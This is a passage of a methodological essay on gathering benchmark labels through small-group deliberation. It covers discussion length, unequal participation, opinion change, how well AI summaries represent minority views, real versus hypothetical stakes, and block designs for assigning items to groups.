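These studies all concern public policy, so applying them to moral scenarios is partly guesswork. Discussion had its largest effects on unfamiliar issues that people had much to learn about, such as tax sharing and gas revenue. A policy item like these probably needs hours of discussion, a briefing, and someone who can answer questions.

The SimBench train case includes every relevant fact in its text, so participants can start discussing reasons immediately, and the main ones may come up within minutes. Opinions shifted in about 15 minutes per question with the Habermas Machine and in ten-minute chats with language models, though neither experiment tested whether more time would have shifted them further. The hospital case suggests that even hours of discussion may not change the average opinion on some moral trade-offs.

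The pesticide dealer's dilemma falls in between, since it needs a little background and some imagination. Ten to fifteen minutes of discussion after a short briefing is a reasonable starting guess for such items, but a project should test it before labeling thousands of them.

### An experiment on minutes

Researchers could measure how verdicts change with discussion time by varying only the length of the discussion. They might take 20 short moral scenarios and 20 policy proposals, and randomly assign groups of ten to discuss an item for 5, 10, 20 or 40 minutes. Every group would get the same briefing, moderator and final survey, with no experts. For comparison, some people would answer immediately and others would answer after thinking alone for ten minutes, which would show how much of any change came from talking.

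To find out how much discussion an issue needs, researchers should have different groups discuss it for different lengths of time. If they instead interrupted one group every few minutes to ask for a verdict, people might stick to their first answer to stay consistent.

For each item, let $P_t$ be the distribution of answers after $t$ minutes. The distance from the longest discussion is

$$D(t) = \text{TVD}(P_t, P_{40})$$

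where TVD is the same distance that SimBench uses. Chance alone would keep this above zero. On an evenly split yes-or-no item, two separate sets of 100 people would differ by almost six percentage points on average even if discussion time made no difference. The researchers should therefore run the 40-minute condition twice and measure the distance between the two sets of answers. Discussion has gone on long enough when $D(t)$, averaged over many items, is no larger than that.

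With ten groups per item in each condition, the experiment would take about 8,300 participant-hours, less than half as many as Meta's 2022 forum. It should detect a typical gap of ten percentage points among the scenarios or among the proposals, but it could easily miss a gap of five. The five-minute condition would also give some idea of whether brief debates between crowdworkers are long enough.

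The 40-minute answers are a standard of comparison but may not be people's final views. Asking everyone again two weeks later would show whether longer discussions produce more lasting answers. If they do, or if opinions are still changing between 20 and 40 minutes, the researchers would need to add longer discussions before choosing a time limit.

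## Who speaks and whose reasons carry weight

A longer discussion leaves time for more arguments, but two or three people may supply most of them. In a labeling project, everyone would normally give a private answer at the end, so the answers of quiet and talkative participants count equally. Talkative participants can still affect the label by changing other people's answers. The size of this effect depends on how unequally people speak and how much what they say changes others' opinions.

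### Measuring unequal participation

The simplest measure is each person's share of the words, posts or speaking turns. Researchers often add up the share of the most active tenth. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, takes everyone's contribution into account. It runs from 0, when all contribute equally, to 1, when one person contributes everything. *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* uses a formula equivalent to

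$$G = \frac{N + 1 - 2\,(r_1 s_1 + r_2 s_2 + \dots + r_N s_N)}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $s_i$ is person $i$'s share of everything the group contributed, and $r_i$ is that person's rank, with 1 for the most active.

Suppose two groups of ten people each speak 1,000 words in total.

| | Words per person | Share of the most active tenth | Share of the quieter half | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
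| Group A | 370, 200, 120, 90, 70, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 37% | 15% | 0.57 |
| Group B | 370 from one person, 70 from each of the others | 37% | 35% | 0.30 |

In group A, multiplying each person's share by their rank and adding up the results gives 2.94. The Gini is therefore (11 − 2 × 2.94)/9, or 0.57. The most active person has the same share in both groups, but the other members' shares are far less equal in group A. As *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) points out, the share of the most active members measures concentration but is not a Gini coefficient.

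The example also shows why a label should come from people's answers rather than the transcript. If the two most talkative people in group A favor an option and the other eight oppose it, supporters speak 57% of the words but make up 20% of the group. Software that inferred the group's view from the transcript could get the label backwards.

### Forums and live groups

Participation in open forums is very unequal. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) examined comments on news articles and found that most commenters posted only once or twice. Its figures leave out people who read without commenting, about 90% of users by a common rule of thumb, so inequality among all users is greater. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality in Reddit comments and found that activity was more concentrated in larger communities,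 although the increase slowed among the very largest. Some accounts posted around ten million comments a month, which no person could do, so anyone measuring an open forum needs to remove bots first.

Recruiting participants does not make them contribute equally. In the British forum experiment by Smith and colleagues, only 526 of the 2,004 people assigned to the forum posted anything. Even if those 526 had all posted equally often, the Gini coefficient for posting would have been about 0.74. Writing statements in Polis is even more unequal. About 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants in the Taiwanese consultation on Uber wrote any, so the Gini for writing was 0.95 or higher. Far more people voted on statements than wrote them, but they could vote only on what those 100 people and the organizers had written.

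The US trial on health evidence allows a closer comparison between written and live discussion.

| Setting | Gini for number of turns or posts | Gini for words |
|---|---|---|
| Single two-hour meeting in person | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Two meetings in person, two and a half hours each | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Three-day panel in person | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Live voice discussion online | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Message board, all participants | 0.75 | 0.70 |
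| Message board, only those who posted | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Most of the message board's inequality came from people who never posted. Those who posted shared the posts about as evenly as they shared speaking turns in person, though their word counts were less equal. Requiring everyone to post might therefore remove much of the inequality. The trial did not test this, and its board was mainly for asking questions, so a board meant for argument might work differently.

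*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* describes the live online groups as "on par" with meeting in person, which is a little generous. Online participants shared the talking significantly less evenly than participants in two of the three in-person methods, and about as evenly as those in the third, a three-day panel whose groups were more than twice as large. Larger groups were less equal in two of the in-person methods, but the online groups, of about 7 to 12 people, showed no such pattern.

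Students lightly moderated the trial's online groups. The Stanford platform's visible queue and 45-second turns should help participants speak more equally, and people at an early event on the platform shared turns as they did at an in-person one. But Gelauff and colleagues don't give a Gini coefficient or similar measure of how equally people spoke at the platform's 54 large events, or report whether its prompts encouraging quiet participants to speak work.

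The best available figure comes from Goyal and colleagues, who analyzed transcripts from the platform's 2021 event with US colleges. On average, 28.4% of the people in a room said nothing on a given agenda item. In a room of ten, that alone implies a Gini of at least 0.3 for turns on that item. Participation over the whole hour may be more equal, since different people may stay silent on different items, but the single-item figure is the relevant one because a benchmark label depends on one item.

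### Gender, age, race and education

Random silence would do little harm to a label based on many rooms, but the problem is more serious if the same kinds of people are quiet in every room. Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues (2021) looked for such patterns in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice*, which studied 1,609 people in 275 sessions on Common Ground for Action, an American platform for live text chat. Participants privately stated which policy options they supported, then discussed the options in groups of 5 to 12 with a human moderator.

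| Group | Compared with | Posts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 8% fewer | No significant difference |
| Non-white participants | White participants | 16% fewer | 17% fewer |
| People over 65 | Youngest group, around 30 and under | 15% fewer | 24% fewer |

Women wrote fewer but longer posts. Kennedy and colleagues think text chat helped because nobody can interrupt a post. Text chat also hides most cues about who is writing. A program that guessed people's gender from their words was right 66% of the time, barely better than the 64% it would have scored by always guessing female. Non-white participants were less satisfied with the outcomes, a statistically significant difference.

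These figures come from a group in which about three-quarters of participants were under 30 and many were students taking part for a class. Participants were not randomly assigned to sessions, so differences in topic or recruitment may explain some of the gaps, even though the researchers adjusted for recruitment method.

Patterns were similar in the health trial's live online voice discussions. Older, better-educated and white participants spoke more, and Black participants spoke less, but gender made no significant difference. Each characteristic's correlation with the number of words spoken was about 0.2 or smaller, so none alone explained more than about 4% of the variation. People with more education also spoke more in person, so that gap had little to do with being online.

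The racial gap, by contrast, persisted in both online settings but not in the in-person ones after the researchers adjusted for age and education. They suggest this is because the online groups had less help from facilitators. That explanation is plausible and would be a concern for automated moderation, but the trial did not vary facilitation separately from the setting.

The evidence is weak for one of the paper's more hopeful findings, that women who posted on the message board wrote about as much as men there, while the same women said less than men in person. The correlations between being a woman and the number of words were −0.08 on the board and −0.14 in person, close enough that chance could explain the difference.

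Little comparable evidence exists for groups run by software. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of research on mass online deliberation, found that few studies of automated facilitation considered gender. Only 13 of the studies it covered reported how many men and women took part.

Changing the moderator can narrow a participation gap without getting the quieter group to contribute more. In the Common Ground for Action data, men wrote less when the moderator had a recognizably female name and women did not write more, so participation became more equal only because men contributed less. A labeling project that tracked only the gap would count this as a success, although participants had heard no additional arguments from women.

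### Opinion mixing

People who speak in a deliberation do not always influence it. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* (2014) describes a large randomized experiment that linked what people said to how much authority others thought they had. In majority-rule groups with few women, women who spoke received more negative than positive interruptions and then lost influence. Counting words would not have revealed this. A project that collects private answers does not need a group vote, and it could also avoid forming groups with only one or two women.

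Surveys taken before and after a discussion can show whether people moved relative to one another. Goyal and colleagues call this opinion mixing and measure it with Kendall's rank correlation. For every pair of participants, they check whether the person who gave the higher rating before deliberating also gave the higher rating afterwards. If $C$ pairs keep their order and $D$ pairs reverse it, then

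$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Suppose four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each moves up one point, every pair keeps its order and $\tau$ is 1, even though all four changed their answers. If their ratings become 5, 3, 7 and 9 instead, the first two people swap order. This reverses one of the six pairs, so $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

In Meta's 2022 forum, the median $\tau$ across the survey's questions was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 among controls. In the 2023 forum, the figures were 0.327 and 0.385. The difference was consistent across questions but small. In 2022, about 38 of every 100 pairs changed order among deliberators, compared with 35 among controls. These counts include ties, which the researchers broke at random. Deliberation therefore reordered about two or three more pairs in every hundred.

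Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting together. The mixing could also be noise, since tired participants who answered carelessly would reverse more pairs too. Surveying everyone again a few weeks later would help tell the two explanations apart, because careless answers would not stay in their new order.

The control group's result may matter more for benchmarks, because people who had no briefing or discussion still changed the order of about a third of pairs. One person's quick answer is therefore an unstable reference, and a benchmark with one annotator per item will contain a lot of this noise.

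### Which arguments change minds

Opinion mixing shows that people moved but not what moved them. To study that, Goyal and colleagues used the transcripts of the 2021 college event, which had 617 participants. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements in three ways:

- whether it opposed the proposal (0), was neutral (1) or supported it (2)
- how well it used examples or anecdotes to back up the speaker's point, from 1 to 5
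- how new its ideas were, from 1 to 5

The researchers then compared rooms that had discussed the same item, adjusting for each room's initial opinions. In rooms where the average statement was one unit more supportive, opinion moved 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing about the item, it moved 1.2 points further, so people seem to be influenced just by listening.

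The link between how supportive a room's statements were and opinion change was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their points better. If the average statement in one room is half a unit more supportive than in another, the expected difference in opinion change is 0.8 points at the average level of justification and about 1.0 where justification is one point higher. Novelty had no significant effect, but its estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect nearly as large as the one for justification.

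This evidence is also observational. The briefing may have already persuaded people in some rooms, who then both spoke in favor and changed their answers. Looking only at silent participants reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, had reached a similar conclusion by tracking who addressed whom in a 2004 online deliberative poll, where 264 people talked by voice in 15 groups. Participants directed about a third of their statements on the topic at a particular person. They gave some justification in 89% of those statements, compared with 69% of statements to the whole group.

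On each of four issues, every justified statement a person received from a more liberal peer was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. On three of those issues, statements from more conservative peers were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction. Learning more facts did not predict opinion change.

Westwood's estimates have a weakness that those of Goyal and colleagues largely avoid. Most peers of someone who starts out very conservative are more liberal, so that person receives more statements from more liberal people. They are also likely to answer more moderately the second time, whatever anyone says, because extreme answers tend to drift back toward the average. Westwood adjusted for how far people were from their group but not for which side they were on, so some of the apparent persuasion may be this drift.

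Taken at face value, the 2021 figures give a rough idea of how much unequal speech could bias a label. In an extreme case, white participants make up 64% of a group and all support a proposal, while all non-white participants oppose it. The average statement scores 1.28 if everyone speaks the same amount, and 1.36 if each non-white participant says 17% less, as on Common Ground for Action. At 1.6 points per unit, that difference would raise the group's average answer by an extra 0.13 points on the scale from 0 to 10.

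That bias is small, but it would point the same way in every room, so adding rooms would not reduce it. Chance differences between rooms are larger. If two equal sides happened to split the talking 70 to 30, the same calculation gives a shift of 0.64 points. But the favored side would vary from room to room, so these errors would mostly cancel out over many rooms.

Skill at arguing may add to the bias. In the health trial's online groups, people with more education also made longer contributions, which leave more room for examples. They could therefore have a larger share of the influence than of the turns. A briefing that gives a concrete example for every option would at least ensure that no option depends on an eloquent supporter. In the pesticide dealer's case, each of the four actions could come with a short account of someone who had taken it. Nobody seems to have tested whether such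 briefings make influence more equal.

Neither the language-model facilitators in the charity experiment nor the bot that posted missing arguments made participation more equal.

### Minority views in AI summaries

A group may hear an unusual argument and still leave it out of the written record. Organizers increasingly use language models to condense discussions, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models in 2025. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had models summarize them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that could score many more summaries from 0 to 1.

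To study minority views, researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They counted opinions as minority views under two separate definitions, either because participants said they thought most Americans disagreed with them or because software picked out the content as unusual.

| Definition of a minority view | Shortfall in representation, tariffs | Shortfall in representation, AI |
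|---|---|---|
| Participants' own judgment | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual content | About 0.03 | About 0.04 |
| Randomly chosen opinions, for comparison | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The shortfalls are modest but well above those in the random comparison. For scale, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall score. The models were from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4, so current ones may do better.

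The people who felt they were in a minority were mostly different from those who held unusual opinions, with an overlap below 10%. Those who felt they were in a minority often expressed doubt, for example by saying they would need more data on tariffs. One of the unusual opinions was that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. A summary can lose the first group's views if it leaves out expressions of doubt, and the second group's if it includes only common themes.

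Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The trained model's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48, and it may give low marks to hesitant or unusual text even when a summary covers that text well. A short summary of 1,000 opinions also has to omit some rare reasons. The problem should be smaller when a model summarizes a single room. In the Habermas Machine's groups of about five people, minority opinions had at least their proportional weight in the statements.

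If people read the summary before giving their final answers, arguments that it omits cannot influence them, and the benchmark label may shift toward the majority. If they answer first, the summary cannot affect the label, but the published record of reasons would still make the minority look smaller or less thoughtful than it was. Organizers could reduce both problems by summarizing each position separately and asking the people who hold it to correct the text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests building fairness requirements into the models but does not test that.

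### People who avoid AI-run deliberation

Using AI to run a deliberation may discourage some people from taking part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas to match the adult population. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as checking facts, summarizing contributions or translating. They randomly described three of the tasks as done by AI and three as done by people. When AI did the task, respondents were less interested in taking part and expected a lower-quality discussion.

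The effect was weaker among people who saw AI as beneficial to society or tended to attribute human qualities to it, and stronger among those who saw it as risky. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new divide in participation based on attitudes toward AI, separate from those of education or income.

The survey measured stated interest in a hypothetical event. Payment might persuade many reluctant people to come, and people who have used an AI facilitator often like it, as participants in the charity experiment did. But those participants had already agreed to take part, so their approval is weak evidence about the people who would decline.

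Bias from who joins could be larger than the effect of unequal speaking, especially on items about AI. Suppose 30% of a population is wary of AI, and 40% of them support letting a chatbot remember past conversations, compared with 80% of everyone else. True support is 68%. If wary people are half as likely to join, they make up about 18% of participants, and measured support rises to about 73%. Discussion might change both groups' views, but wary people would still be underrepresented.

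Weighting by age, gender and education would not fix this if attitudes toward AI vary within those groups. Organizers could ask all invitees for their views on AI before describing how the event will run, then weight the participants to match all invitees. They could also randomly vary whether the invitation describes the moderator as AI or as software that manages a speaking queue, if both descriptions were accurate. Comparing who accepts each version would show how many people stay away because of the label "AI", and whether their answers to the recruitment survey differ from those of the people who come.

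## Hypothetical scenarios and decisions with real consequences

Even when people participate equally in a discussion, they may still treat an invented case as an exercise. Most mini-publics discuss a policy that some organization may act on, as the Finnish participants did with initiatives that were going to parliament. Someone who labels the pesticide dealer's dilemma doesn't affect any real dealer, and will probably never learn how the label affected a model's score. If people judge differently when their decisions have real consequences, the results of deliberative polls may not apply to benchmark items.

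### Why consequences might improve reasoning

In 1990 the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of motivated reasoning. In directional reasoning, people look for arguments that support a conclusion they already favor. In accuracy-motivated reasoning, they try to get the answer right. Kunda concluded that people are more likely to aim for accuracy when they think their views will matter and when they have to share their reasons.

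Fishkin and his colleagues use this idea to explain why deliberation can bring partisans closer together. Partisans often hold a position without having seriously considered the other side's arguments. If they start trying to get the answer right, those arguments can change their minds.

A crowdworker labeling invented items alone meets neither of Kunda's two conditions for being careful, because the answers have no real consequences and the worker doesn't have to defend them to anyone. Members of a group still have to defend their answers to one another, so discussion may supply much of the motivation to be careful by itself.

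The polls are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, because the organizers did not vary whether participants expected their views to count. In the 2021 climate poll, Republicans moved toward Democrats while the control group barely moved. But the deliberators also received a briefing and could talk to experts and opponents, which could also explain the shift.

### Real and hypothetical moral choices

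In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), Belgian students faced a live version of the trolley problem. Each student saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. They were told that a painful shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students only read about the setup, and 66% of them said they would press it. No mouse received a shock, but the experimenters revealed this only afterwards.

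In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite an earlier experiment of theirs that had the opposite result. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by taking a meal from one other child.

| Experiment | Would redirect the harm, hypothetical | Redirected the harm, real | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
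| Shocks to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% | +18 |
| Orphanage meals, British participants | 91% | 80% | −11 |
| Orphanage meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% | −24 |

Under SimBench's basic formula, a model that predicted 66% for the mice would score 100 against the hypothetical answers and 47 against the real choices. The gaps between the two go in both directions, so no single correction would make hypothetical labels match real choices.

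The mouse experiment is weaker evidence about deliberation than about snap decisions. The students had only twenty seconds to decide, which left little time to weigh reasons. Although the results were much the same without the most skeptical students, students only half believed the "real" condition and were on average 55% sure that no shock would come.

Researchers have argued more about whether a person's hypothetical answers predict their real choices. Bostyn and colleagues found no significant link between students' ratings of ten written dilemmas and their choices in a real dilemma involving mice. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalyzed the data with a different measure and found a borderline link. In reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) defended the original analysis but conceded that the study was too small to show that the ratings predicted real choices less well than they predicted hypothetical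 ones.

Later studies did find a link between people's hypothetical answers and their real decisions. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose whether two volunteers or one other volunteer would receive a real, painful shock, and their earlier hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted their choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the same link "only very modest". *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes the wider evidence as "rather mixed" and notes that many studies measured each person only once, which leaves a lot of noise in the data.

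This dispute matters less for labeling than it might seem, because a label records how a group answers and doesn't change if individuals swap answers. The shift from 66% to 84% is more worrying because it changes the distribution of answers.

Written items tend to leave out details that influenced some participants in the human-shock study, such as who has already suffered and who is alone. When participants faced the same choice a second time, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain evenly. Some thought two people suffering together were better off than one suffering alone. A group could weigh such reasons about a hypothetical case too, but only if the item includes these details.

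### Detail can stand in for reality

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had participants choose how much of £20 to keep and how much to spend on reducing a series of shocks to another person. Participants with real money kept £12.52 on average, while those who read a short description of the choice kept an imaginary £1.53.

The format may explain part of that gap. The written version asked people whether they would keep the £20 or spend it to stop all the shocks, while the real version let them decide pound by pound over 20 rounds. Anyone who would have kept half had no obvious way to say so in the written version, and its results are consistent with two of the 26 readers keeping everything and the rest keeping nothing.

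The team then gradually added detail to the hypothetical version. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the person who would supposedly receive the shocks, felt a sample shock and completed all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as people with real money. With groups this small, the team could have missed a difference of £3, but the original gap was £11.

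This is encouraging for deliberation, since a good discussion also helps people picture a case. In the pesticide dealer's dilemma, someone who has run a small shop could describe what it's like to lose half its customers. But none of these experiments included group discussion, so they don't show whether it has the same effect as a sample shock.

### Judging someone else's decision

A person labeling a benchmark judges what someone else, or a model, should do. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) describes the closest match to this task, a quiz in which five contestants were about to lose £10 each. Another person could press a button so that a different contestant lost £10 instead. Some participants decided whether to press the button, and others judged what the person deciding should do.

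About 78% of the choosers pressed the button, but only 57% of the observers who took a side said they should. Stakes also seemed to change people's judgments. People who read about a similar game show were more inclined to say that an audience member should press than that a contestant should. In the real quiz, observers leaned the other way, with 67% saying that a contestant should press and 47% saying that an audience member should.

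The evidence for the reversal is weak. It comes from comparing separate samples, and the difference between the two roles was not statistically significant in the written version with £10 prizes. But the experiment measured the right thing for labeling, and a larger version with discussion before the judgment would be very useful.

### Perceived consequence in surveys and votes

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because governments use surveys to find out what people would pay for public goods such as clean water. They use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the charge is real. Many economists now think the bias depends on whether people believe their answers could affect a decision.

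Vossler and Evans (2009), in *Bridging the Gap between the Field and the Lab*, tested this with votes on whether everyone in a session should pay for a classroom recycling container. They compared five kinds of vote:

- a binding majority vote
- an advisory vote, in which the organizers said only that more yes votes made approval more likely
- a vote in which the organizers held a quarter of all votes
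- a vote in which the organizers held three-quarters of all votes
- a purely hypothetical vote

Let $q(R)$ be the chance that the proposal passes with $R$ yes votes. If $R$ other people vote yes, a voter's expected gain from voting yes instead of no is

$$\left[q(R+1) - q(R)\right]\left(U_{\text{pass}} - U_{\text{fail}}\right)$$

where the $U$ terms are how good each outcome is for that voter. If one more vote cannot change the chance of passing, the first bracket is zero, and a careless answer costs the voter nothing. If there is any chance that it matters, the best vote is the honest one, even when other people share the decision.

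The results largely fit this reasoning. Compared with the binding vote, Vossler and Evans found bias in the hypothetical vote and among participants who thought their advisory votes would not matter, but not among those who thought their advisory votes counted.

Vossler and Watson (2013), in *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they compared survey answers with a real referendum on a property tax for conservation. The survey predicted too few yes votes, but the gap disappeared among respondents who believed that their answers could affect policy. The study did not randomly assign this belief, though, and people who hold it may differ from others in ways that also affect how they vote.

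*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analyzed 131 studies and found that stressing consequences was one of several methods associated with less bias. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* reports a 95% reduction. That figure concerns spending, where survey respondents can say yes without paying, so it is not a reason to expect the same reduction on moral dilemmas. In *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda*, a survey that closely matched a later binding vote showed no hypothetical bias.

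Labeling in small groups has the advantage that participants can see their answers affect the label. In a group of ten, each person's answer moves the group's label by ten percentage points. In a forum the size of Meta's in 2022, one answer would move the total by about a hundredth of a point. Participants may still doubt that the label affects any model.

### Advisory and empowered mini-publics

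An advisory mini-public makes recommendations that an authority can ignore, while an empowered one makes the decision. If the voting results also apply to mini-publics, the two kinds should reach similar conclusions as long as advisory participants believe the authority will consider their recommendations.

Randomized comparisons of deliberation about hypothetical scenarios and deliberation about real decisions are hard to find. Comparing existing assemblies would not show whether real consequences change how people deliberate, because authorities choose which issues to hand over and people may be more willing to attend if they will have real power. Opinions shifted in the Habermas Machine experiments even though no public body was waiting to act on the results, so people can change their minds without having binding power. Having that power could still affect how carefully they reason.

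A direct test would randomly assign groups to discuss the same proposals under one of three promises: an organization will follow the majority, will consider the result, or will use the answers only for research. All three promises would have to be true. Researchers could compare the verdicts and use the index of Niemeyer and colleagues to check whether groups with more power connected their reasons to their choices more consistently.

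### The case for leaving stakes out

Real stakes can also make judgments worse. The people who kept £12.52 while someone else received shocks probably did not think they were behaving as a good person would. A benchmark that used their conduct as its reference would reward models for the same selfishness. For items about what a model should do, people's answers to the hypothetical scenario may be better labels.

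Colman and colleagues argue that moral judgments are worth studying even when they don't match behavior. Plunkett and Greene add that trolley problems are most useful for revealing how people think and are not meant to predict behavior. Gold and colleagues note that a difference between real and hypothetical answers doesn't show which is correct.

Consequences also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine members of a group give a proposal an average rating of 5 out of 10, and the tenth thinks it deserves a 7. An honest 7 raises the group's average to 5.2, but a 10 raises it to 5.5. If the average decides a policy, the tenth member may well answer 10 to bring the average closer to 7.

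These objections apply most strongly to giving participants a personal stake. In the mouse and quiz experiments, participants gained nothing from either choice, but animals or other people stood to lose. This design is better for labeling because it gives the judgment real consequences without paying anyone to be selfish. A benchmark meant to predict behavior would instead need records of what people do.

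### Giving labels real consequences

The cheapest remedy is to tell participants how researchers will use their answers. Survey researchers have often tried this with good results, but mostly on questions about money. The statement must be true. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people who have been deceived in one experiment remain suspicious for months, which would be a serious problem for a project that invites the same people back.

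Organizers might truthfully tell participants that researchers will score named models against the group's answers and publish the results. They should then ask participants whether they believe the labels will affect any model and whether they think their own answer affects the label. To measure the effect of this statement, organizers should give it to a random half of the groups, because comparing believers with doubters would repeat the weakness in Vossler and Watson's survey.

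A stronger remedy is to make a random subset of verdicts binding. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026), 301 people chose which of other participants' $1 bonuses a trolley would destroy. They answered 15 scenarios, knowing that one scenario and one person would be drawn at random and that person's choice in it carried out. Their choices in hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier significantly predicted these choices. Gold and colleagues also carried out one randomly chosen participant's decision.

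A developer could promise that its model will follow the verdicts on 1% of a benchmark's items, drawn at random after the discussions end. If someone judged six items, there would be about a 6% chance that at least one became binding. If the pesticide dealer's case were drawn, the model would favor the chosen action when a person in a similar position asked for advice.

The rule for choosing the verdict affects how honestly people answer. If the developer follows the most popular of four actions, someone whose favorite has little support has a reason to vote for their second choice. If the developer instead follows the answer of one participant drawn at random, that reason disappears, because each answer either decides the case or has no effect. A developer might not want to be bound by one stranger's opinion, but it could limit the draw to items on which it would accept any of the four actions.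 That would exclude many of the most serious dilemmas, which would have to stay hypothetical.

Such draws have worked with small sums of money and individual choices, but nobody seems to have tried them with a language model's policy or with deliberating groups. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI put public input to real use, but that input consisted of general principles rather than verdicts on cases.

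Benchmark builders could also draw items from real conversations between users and chatbots. These would supply details that invented scenarios lack and show participants that the question had mattered to someone. The experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that such detail can bring hypothetical answers closer to real ones, but none used items taken from conversations.

Privacy limits this remedy. Users would have to consent, and removing names, places and jobs could also remove the facts that make a case difficult. The user has probably acted by the time a group discusses the conversation, so the verdict comes too late to help them. Combining real conversations with the binding draw would let the verdict help future users, since the group would be deciding what the model tells the next person who asks.

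## Dividing thousands of items among many small groups

No group could get through thousands of items, so organizers have to split the list. The rooms in a session on the Stanford platform normally share one agenda, but a labeling project would give different rooms different items.

In matrix sampling, each person answers only some of the questions, which are assigned so that every question still gets enough answers. Large school assessments use this method because no pupil could sit the whole test. In a labeling project, each group would take the place of a person, since everyone in a group answers the same items.

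### Deciding which group gets which items

If organizers drew each group's items at random, some items would come up often and others hardly at all. A balanced incomplete block design prevents this. Every group discusses the same number of items, every item goes to the same number of groups, and every pair of items meets in the same number of groups. "Incomplete" means that no group sees the whole list. Seven groups can cover seven items this way:

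| Group | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D |
| 2 | B | C | E |
| 3 | C | D | F |
| 4 | D | E | G |
| 5 | E | F | A |
| 6 | F | G | B |
| 7 | G | A | C |

Suppose there are $v$ items and $b$ groups, with $k$ items per group, $r$ groups per item, and $\lambda$ groups for each pair of items. A balanced design has to satisfy

$$vr = bk \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda(v-1) = r(k-1)$$

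In the table, $v$ and $b$ are 7, $k$ and $r$ are 3, and $\lambda$ is 1.

Any two groups in the table share exactly one item. Shared items, or linking items, let researchers compare groups that otherwise discussed different things. A simple model is

$$y_{gi} = \mu_i + a_g + e_{gi}$$

where $y_{gi}$ is the share of group $g$ that approves of the action in item $i$, $\mu_i$ is the label the researchers want, $a_g$ is the group's general lean, and $e_{gi}$ is everything else. If group 5 approves less often than the other groups on every item it shares with them, the model attributes this to the group's lean and raises the estimates for its items.

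Random assignment already makes leans cancel out over many groups, so linking matters most when groups differ for a known reason, such as recruitment in different countries. The model also assumes that a group's lean carries over from one item to the next. This is plausible for proposals about taxes but much less so for the dilemmas in D2VBench, whose four possible actions have no common direction.

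### An example with 3,000 items

Suppose a project has 3,000 items and wants six groups of ten people to discuss each one, with each group covering five items an hour. That makes 18,000 discussions, which take 3,600 room-hours and 36,000 participant-hours. The project would need about twice the 1,736 room-hours of the largest event on the Stanford platform. It would need about 60% of the room-hours of all 54 of the platform's large events combined, according to the records that Gelauff and colleagues list.

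Five items an hour is a fast pace. Instructions take about five minutes, which leaves 11 minutes for each item, but only if the organizers drop the phase in which groups write questions for experts.

A balanced design for the whole list is impossible, because an item that goes to six groups shares a group with only 24 others. Pairing it with all 2,999 would take about 750 groups per item. Organizers could instead split the list into 120 sets of 25 and balance each set separately, since six groups are exactly enough to pair an item with the other 24 in its set.

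They would write the 25 items in a five-by-five grid. Each row would be one group's agenda, and so would each column. The other twenty agendas would follow diagonals that wrap around the edges of the grid, moving down one row at a time and across by one, two, three or four columns. Every item would go to six groups and appear with every other item in its set once. The five rows cover all 25 items, as do the five columns and each kind of diagonal. After the first 600 rooms, the project would therefore have ten people's answers to every one of the 3,000 items, which makes this a convenient point to check for problems.

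In this plan, no two sets share an item. To link the sets, organizers could put 24 new items in each, plus one item common to all of them. They would then need 125 sets and 3,750 room-hours, about 4% more, and 750 groups would discuss the common item. Organizers could instead link the sets with a short survey that everyone answers before the discussion. The survey uses no discussion time and covers more than one topic, but it can show only how groups differed before they talked.

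### Why ten people in a room count as fewer than ten

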